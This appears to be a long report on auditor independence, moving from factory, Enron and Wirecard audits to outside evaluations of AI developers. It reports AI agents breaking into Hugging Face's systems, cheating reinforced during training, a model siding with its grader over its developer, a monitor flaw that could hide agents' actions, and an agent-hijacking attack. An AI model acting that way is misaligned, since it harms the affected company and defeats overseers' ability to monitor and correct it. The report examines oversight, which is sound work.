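Large clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

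| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | +0.14 |
| The team was all female, compared with all male | +0.35 |
| The team was mixed, compared with all male | almost +0.5 |

The effect of payment is fairly small, at about 8%. Gujarat's reform had a much larger effect, but it also changed who chose the auditor and added back-checks. In the factory study, payment may have had little effect because the brand nearly always decided who would be audited and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little power to choose a lenient auditor.

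Audit teams with more training or experience recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. A postgraduate degree made no detectable difference. Short and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gender results, including that the workers in these factories are mostly women and may talk more openly to female auditors, but the study didn't test these explanations. Auditors recorded 0.2 more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

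The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent certain auditors to the worst factories. But nobody knows how many violations each factory really had, so a team that records more of them may be more thorough, or may be writing up trivial faults that a colleague would sensibly ignore.

A single missed violation can matter more than auditors' average performance. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

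### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Enron, an American energy company, used partnerships run by its own finance staff to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts.

Andersen knew a lot about these partnerships because it had advised on them. A committee of Enron's board found that Andersen had given "structuring advice" on two groups of deals and billed $5.7 million for it (CNN, 2002). The committee concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities (CNNMoney, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). It also criticised the auditors for not telling the board's audit committee that controls over the deals were failing (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, *Report of Investigation*, 2002).

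Andersen replied that the directors were trying to shift the blame. The objection has some merit, since Winokur was on the board when it approved the partnerships. A U.S. Senate report on the board's role also describes briefings in which Andersen discussed high-risk areas of Enron's accounting, so the directors had some warning, even if Andersen didn't tell them about the weak controls.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, argued that the money could not have influenced the firm. He said that Enron supplied a fraction of 1% of the fees of a $10 billion organisation, according to the trade publication CFO.

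Berardino's arithmetic was right, but it makes the failure harder to explain. A 1% chance of losing one year's revenue would have cost Andersen an expected $100 million, almost twice what Enron paid it, so a firm that weighed those sums should have been strict. A plausible explanation is that the partners who handled Enron had different interests from the firm. Losing Enron would have hurt Andersen only slightly but would have been a disaster for the partner in charge of the account, while the firm's other partners would bear most of the losses from a scandal. An AI auditor's size is therefore weak evidence of its independence unless someone without a stake in the client can overrule the audit team.

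In October 2001, an Andersen manager told staff in Houston to work overtime to shred documents about Enron, according to a memo reported by CFO. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. The criminal case concerned the destruction of evidence, so no court ever decided whether Andersen had knowingly approved false accounts. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, the chairman said investors had lost $70 billion.

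### EY at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY audited Wirecard from 2009 to 2019 and approved its accounts without reservations, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. EY had also carried out a special forensic investigation at the company, so it had more reason than most auditors to be suspicious.

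The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money Wirecard claimed to have there. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate international fraud. Both accounts could be true, because forged documents can deceive an honest auditor. But asking the bank would have given EY evidence that Wirecard did not control. An AI auditor that relies on a developer's own logs takes a similar risk.

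Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) concluded that the audit firm had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. The law prevented the body from naming the firm, but The Independent identified it as EY's German arm. The body fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients of public interest, such as listed companies, though it could keep those it had. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. Seven others gave up their licences, which ended the cases against them.

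Wirecard's insolvency administrator is suing EY for €1.5 billion, 3,000 times the fine, and Germany's highest civil court has ordered EY to give him access to its files. Investors have had more difficulty. According to the law firm Heuking (2025), a court ruled that their joint test case could not include claims against EY, and their lawyers planned to appeal the ruling. A lenient auditor deciding whether to approve doubtful accounts might reasonably expect a modest fine soon and a large but uncertain bill many years later.

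### What notorious failures leave out

These cases do not show how often auditors approve false accounts, because investigators usually examine an audit only after a company has collapsed. If a company hides its losses and then recovers, the auditor's approval of false accounts may never come to light, and nobody opens an inquiry into a correct audit.

Studying only failed audits also makes it hard to tell what caused the failures. Suppose 90% of large companies buy consulting from their auditors. About 90% of failed audits would then involve consulting, even if the consulting did no harm. To learn whether consulting matters, researchers need to compare failed audits with audits that went well.

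Counting punishments is not a reliable way to measure how common cheating is. Bennett and colleagues report that New York officials made almost 7,000 checks on car inspection stations in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences, or one for every 40 checks. An undercover programme in Salt Lake City in 2001 caught nearly 10% of stations openly testing one car in place of another. The two programmes differed in too many ways for a close comparison, but the contrast suggests that a count can depend heavily on how officials look for cheating.

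A single case can also involve many false certificates. In 2011, New York police arrested four inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for cars they had not tested (Automotive Fleet, 2011). The only reliable way to estimate how often audits fail is to repeat a random sample of them, as researchers did in Gujarat.

### Inspecting, restricting and rotating auditors

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to hand over the role after five years.

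The evidence for public inspection is encouraging. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors in countries that admitted American inspectors with those in countries that refused them. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. But inspection can't prevent every failure. Germany already had a public oversight body during some of the Wirecard audits, and that body didn't issue its decision on the audits until 2023, almost three years after the company collapsed.

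The evidence that consulting makes auditors lenient is less clear. Short and colleagues cite research by Pierce and Toffel, which found that inspectors with lucrative opportunities to sell other services were laxer. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to warn that a client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found that companies that bought tax advice from their auditor later had to correct their accounts less often. Giving the advice may have taught the auditor more about the company, or more careful companies may have bought more of it.

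An auditor that has helped design an arrangement must later judge its own advice. Andersen's work for Enron suggests that this is a better reason to ban auditors from advising the companies they audit than the size of the fees. An AI auditor that had helped a developer build its safeguards would also have to judge its own work, even if it had helped for free.

Rotation replaces auditors who have grown too close to a client, but it also discards what they have learned. The factory study supports changing the individuals, since teams with a returning member recorded 4% fewer violations. By the study's estimates, however, replacing a returning auditor with someone who had taken two fewer training courses would cancel almost all of that gain. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that Chinese auditors corrected clients' accounts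 more often in a partner's last year before rotation and in the successor's first. Departing partners have good reason to correct errors before a colleague reviews their files.

Changing the whole firm is more disruptive than rotating people within it. The European Union generally requires listed companies and banks to change audit firms after ten years, and Short and colleagues note that California makes companies change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas emissions every six years. Italy required companies to change audit firms long before the rest of Europe did, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of Italian companies' accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. There are few AI auditors and replacing them is slow, which favours rotating people within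 a firm, although the firm would still want to keep the client.

Germany adopted stricter versions of all these measures in 2021, too late to apply to EY's work for Wirecard. The new law strengthened financial supervision, shortened the rotation periods, tightened the limits on consulting and raised the damages a negligent auditor may have to pay.

### Security certificates with little behind them

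Many AI companies already use outside assessments to convince business customers that their data is safe. The most common are SOC 2, a report by an accounting firm on how a company protects its customers' data, and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The company being assessed normally pays for the assessment.

In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

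In a more recent but unproven case, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits, of faking its clients' compliance. Writing in *Delve* in March 2026, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company invented evidence and drafted the auditors' conclusions, which obliging audit firms then signed. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

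Delve denies this. According to The American Bazaar, the company says that it issues no audit reports, that clients may choose their own auditors, and that the supposed fake evidence consisted of templates. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive called the allegations "falsified". Oliver takes the claims seriously in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* but says he has not verified them.

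Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because honest auditors also use standard text. Identical test results for companies with very different systems would be harder to explain. To settle the question, an investigator would have to examine the auditors' working papers and repeat some of the tests.

AI companies were among those affected. Inc. names Wispr Flow and 11x as Delve clients that said they were moving to competitors. It also names Lovable, which says it is not a Delve customer. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves be legally liable.

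Even if the allegations are false, the arrangement creates commercial pressure that a rule about individual clients would not address. A software company that prepares hundreds of clients for audits and recommends auditors to them can become an audit firm's main source of business. The firm could lose any one client without much harm, but failing too many of them could end the referrals. A regulator of AI audits would therefore need to know who introduced the auditor to the developer, as well as who paid for the audit.

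## How outside audits of AI developers have worked in practice

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, they examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. OpenAI invited these evaluators voluntarily. By late 2026, some evaluators were working inside developers' offices, where they could study unreleased models and confidential records. The published terms show how much control the developers kept.

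### Who the evaluators are and what they accept

OpenAI's outside testers included the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who run them, and Pattern Labs is a commercial security firm.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download those models, but it would need a developer's permission to evaluate an unreleased model.

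For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each developer. After the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. Readers get METR's own conclusions, but the developers decided how much of the confidential evidence readers could see. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to new models, which should reduce the pressure to finish before a launch.

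The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a similar funding policy. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI refuses money from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. A developer can withdraw free use, but an evaluator can withstand that loss more easily if the developer doesn't also fund its salaries.

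Commercial auditors usually need to charge fees. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's policy, OpenAI gives outside assessors either funding or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the result. The prospect of repeat work could still influence assessors.

Government institutes have public funding, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. The post also shows why evaluators need time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit them. After more analysis, it combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. With less time, CAISI might have reported the flaws as harmless.

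| Evaluator | Main funding | What it accepts from developers | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access to models and free use, but no payment for assessments | METR writes the report, but developers have approved which confidential facts it can include |
| AVERI | Donations | Free use of models, but no cash from leading developers or their executives | The parties agree beforehand who will receive the results |
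| Commercial firms | Clients and investors | Fees, and sometimes other business | Each contract decides |
| Government institutes | Taxes | Early access to models | Depends on the agreement with the developer |

### A test that Google could not see

AVERI's first pilot, in the summer of 2026, addressed the risk that a developer could see an evaluator's test questions. An evaluator normally sends its questions to a model through the developer's service, so the developer can read them and could train later models to answer them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never hand over a proprietary model.

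AVERI and Google DeepMind used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can show what code is running, to test a Google model. Both sides first approved the code. Google then put its encrypted model into the enclave, and AVERI put in encrypted questions from a set Google had never seen. MINT Research reports that only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

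AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code in the pilot because some of it was proprietary. AVERI also still had to trust Google to some extent, because Google's own services signed and verified the record of what the enclave had run. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small enough to run on one chip, and larger models would need many.

Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for the work. The pilot showed that the method could work, but the public did not learn whether Gemini was safe, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score for the model. The technical report on the pilot puts the extra computing cost at under 5%. Most of the expense came from lawyers and people reviewing code.

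### New York City's audits of hiring software

Developers agreed to all of these tests voluntarily. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

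An auditor isn't independent under the law if it helped develop, distribute or use the software, or if it has an employment relationship with the employer or the software's vendor. It also can't have a financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee doesn't disqualify it, so the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

Few employers have published the documents required by Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The law covers only software that plays a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing ignored the law or had nothing to report.

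For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They found that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and that auditors had trouble getting data from the companies involved.

The city did little to fill these gaps. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) reported that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that software scored them.

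Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. In New York, many employers could avoid even that by deciding the law did not apply to them. In those cases there was no auditor, so the law's rules on auditor independence had little effect.

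### Six days investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and they published their report on 26 August. Since METR takes no fees, the team probably faced little financial pressure, but OpenAI still controlled the evidence and the time available.

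The investigators first had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The team used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board on which the agents had communicated. Even if all three researchers were there every day, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day.

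They therefore gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. They disclosed this in their report and warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work often left out key details, was wrong or was overconfident. Researchers can check the passages an agent flags, but they may never look at an important passage it overlooked.

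The scope left a larger gap. MINT Research reports that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on 29 July to exclude how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI might correct it. OpenAI discussed the training in its own report, published the same day. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI did disclose these unflattering findings, but no outsider checked whether its account was complete. Michael Chen, an AI adviser to California's emergency services office, called for an outside investigation of the excluded part.

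The agents' transcripts came from OpenAI's own records, so *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* would grade the investigation no higher than 1 out of 3. Nothing suggests that OpenAI altered the transcripts, but the investigators would have had trouble noticing if it had.

The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's other incidents. In a November lawsuit against the company, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It therefore matters which incident OpenAI opens to outsiders, though this one was so prominent that the company had little choice.

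Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

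METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their pilot review of its AI monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. There are good reasons to withhold instructions for evading a monitor, but less reason to stop evaluators from telling readers that something is missing. To its credit, OpenAI allowed them to publish an unflattering summary. OpenAI said that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

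### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced longer pilots with four groups whose staff would work inside the company. The groups were METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it |
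| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | OpenAI agreed to a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

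OpenAI has four assessors, but most of their questions are covered by only one of them. If Transluce misses a weakness in OpenAI's tests, Goodfire is unlikely to find it. Apollo and METR overlap the most, as both will look for misbehaviour in training. Constantin reported that OpenAI had said in September that it expected assessors to divide the work according to their expertise. This makes good use of scarce experts but reduces overlap.

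Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They can also see selected tests, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

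Transluce and its staff take no payment, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks. OpenAI approves each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has reason to vet people who may see its secrets, but the same power would let it exclude a known critic. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

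Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around, and examining such models is one of the main reasons to work inside a developer. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on an internal-only one, its public report could include only the results for the released models.

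OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. The committee is less independent than an outside regulator would be, but it is separate from the staff whose work Transluce is assessing.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, with a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi, a newsletter that reproduces many of the terms, Apollo can also explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

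A rule about conversations with employees may be more restrictive. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but OpenAI may learn what its employees have been saying. If only three people knew about the monitor, a request to confirm the story would almost identify the source. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of whistleblowing suggests that Apollo could partly remedy this by also asking OpenAI to confirm facts that nobody had raised, so that a request would reveal less about who had spoken.

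OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and the case of Goodfire shows why these matter. According to the newsletter thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An assessor whose owners might sell it to the developer has an unusually strong incentive to stay friendly, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence. The newsletter compares Goodfire's role to ordinary contract work for OpenAI, and the work's stated audience supports that description.

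### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November pilots give assessors much more access than earlier testers usually had, but less than he promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations with staff help assessors find their own blind spots. An assessor that can read only the documents OpenAI chooses may not know what else to request.

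Mother Jones reports that in October METR asked OpenAI for nearly the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying the same questions would have, so that it could run experiments on unreleased models. METR also proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and an analysis of OpenAI's internal incidents. OpenAI limited the first assessment to one training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

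None of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. An assessor could therefore find that a model behaves well without learning that the company had skipped a promised precaution. According to Constantin, OpenAI had raised the question itself in September, when its list of priorities for outside assessors included whether its teams had followed the conditions in their safety arguments.

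OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to interview more people and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. OpenAI also has a real security problem, because an assessor who works with several developers could reveal one developer's secrets to another, even by accident. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

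These are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier, when OpenAI already knew about the risks to its secrets. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step but that METR's scope was extremely narrow. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

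More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in 2026 proposing a stricter standard. They urged companies to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They also urged companies to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Groups with equal access could check one another's findings, which four assessors with different assignments mostly can't do. Transluce's terms meet the letter's standard on disclosure fairly well, but its restrictions on redaction and internal models fall short of full editorial control.

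### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic was the first to pledge to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman made his promise in response. For the first evaluation, Anthropic chose Accenture, which was already a business partner. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but Arthur Andersen's work for Enron showed that a large firm can still lack independence from its client.

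Transluce disclosed much about its own arrangement that a promise of access does not cover. Readers of an Accenture report would also need to know who approved Accenture's staff, what Anthropic paid, who could redact the text and where Accenture could take a dispute. Without those details, they could not tell whether Anthropic had kept more or less control than OpenAI.

METR, another outside evaluator, published an assessment in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. The published evaluation therefore gave Anthropic's critics new arguments.

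### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, which takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The dispute is about how the two events are connected. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. It could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext to punish someone who helped an evaluator find embarrassing facts. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether anyone authorised it, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches. The researchers' involvement in the investigation shows only that OpenAI could have had a motive to retaliate.

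In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) cites the firings as evidence that it is dangerous to let AI companies regulate themselves. He used to work at a leading AI developer and now helps whistleblowers, so he knows the subject well but isn't neutral.

All three researchers later criticised the November pilots for making it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why access was being negotiated at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

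The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking frankly, whatever OpenAI's reason was. An engineer deciding whether to tell Apollo about a switched-off monitor knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with evaluators. She may not know exactly why they were dismissed, so the safest response is to say less.

### Interference and the opportunity for it

Much of the criticism of these audits concerns powers that a developer could misuse. OpenAI, for example, can reject a proposed assessor, refuse access, request redactions or decline to confirm what an employee said. Each power has a legitimate purpose, and having it doesn't prove that OpenAI has misused it.

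There is better evidence that developers have limited what evaluators could examine. In 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. The agreed scopes of the Hugging Face investigation and METR's embedded assessment left out questions that outsiders wanted answered. These limits could have changed what the evaluators found, whether or not OpenAI intended them to.

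Apollo made a stronger complaint in December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot. It said OpenAI had narrowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, said that in OpenAI's view the work extended only to a single stretch of training for a single model. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. OpenAI had said Apollo would receive models, training records, monitoring information and help from staff. That statement could be true even if the records covered only a small part of the training.

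Apollo's earlier research suggests why this limit matters. It tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an experimental training run. In one scenario, a late version sided with the program grading it over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version, MINT Research reports. An assessor who saw only the earlier version would have underestimated the problem. Apollo also worries that such behaviour could peak in the middle of training and be hidden by the end. It had therefore proposed in July that assessors see the saved versions, the training data and how developers responded to warning signs.

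Evaluators may also hold back to keep their access. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and names no one, but it is close to direct testimony of commercial pressure.

None of these episodes shows a developer changing an evaluator's conclusion. How reassuring that is depends on whether the evaluator was free to report such interference. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers make a misleading redaction in 20% of audits, and that evaluators who are free to disclose it do so 90% of the time. If such an evaluator reports no problem, the chance of a misleading redaction falls to about 2.4% (0.02 out of 0.82). If the contract forbids disclosure, readers can infer nothing from the evaluator's silence, and the chance stays at 20%.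 METR and Redwood had that kind of restriction when they published their summary of OpenAI's monitoring system. Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its evaluation, so it was able to tell the public in December that it considered its access too narrow.

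## Proposals and laws on who appoints, pays and licenses AI auditors

In the embedded pilots, developers chose their own assessors and negotiated what the assessors could see. Several proposals would move some of these decisions to a government, a shared fund or an insurer. The proposal that has led to the most legislation lets developers choose their auditors, but only from a government-approved list.

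### How licensed verifiers would work

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a professor now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market of private regulators that governments would license. The law professor Gabriel Weil recounts in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme, and that the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. These private regulators are now usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

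Suppose a government adopts the scheme for AI models that can attack computer networks. It first sets an outcome, for instance that criminals using a released model must fail to break into a standard set of protected networks. It does not say how to achieve or test this. It then licenses several IVOs that have shown they can measure that outcome. If Larkspur, the invented developer, chooses to take part, it picks one of the IVOs and pays it. The IVO works out detailed requirements and tests the model. If Larkspur meets the requirements, the IVO certifies it, which gives it partial protection from certain lawsuits. If developers that the IVO certified keep missing the government's outcome, the government can revoke the IVO's licence.

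Hadfield and Clark's version would let an IVO penalize a developer that misbehaves. According to Scholl, an IVO in Fathom's version can only drop the developer, and would lose the developer's fees by doing so.

Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, adds that IVOs could separate technical facts from political choices. Scholl doubts this because solid evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept vaccines out of politics.

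### Objections to the model, and the replies

Scholl and Weil both compare IVOs to the credit rating agencies, which also depended on repeat business from the firms they judged. The American government had approved those agencies too. Scholl thinks government approval made little difference, because any penalty for lenient ratings would come about ten years later and never be large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

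Supporters reply that a government can revoke the licence of an IVO that grades too easily. How well this works depends on what the licence is worth and how often the government would notice easy grading. Suppose an IVO expects $18 million in future profits and has a 20% chance of losing its licence if it gives a false pass. Its expected loss is $3.6 million, far below the $50 million that an undeserved pass was worth to the developer in the earlier examples. The threat should work better against ordinary commercial pressure, where the IVO may be risking its licence for a single $500,000 fee.

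The government also has to be willing to revoke licences. Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The same problem would arise sooner with AI auditors. If a state has approved only five IVOs, revoking one licence would remove a fifth of them and could delay audits unrelated to the offence.

Weil's more basic objection is that a government with the experts to tell an honest IVO from a lenient one would have much less need for IVOs. Those experts would have to be able to second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. The objection is partly right, but it overstates how many experts the government would need. A team that repeats one audit in ten can be much smaller than a team that does all ten, though it would still need enough skill to repeat the hardest tests and the legal right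 to see the same evidence.

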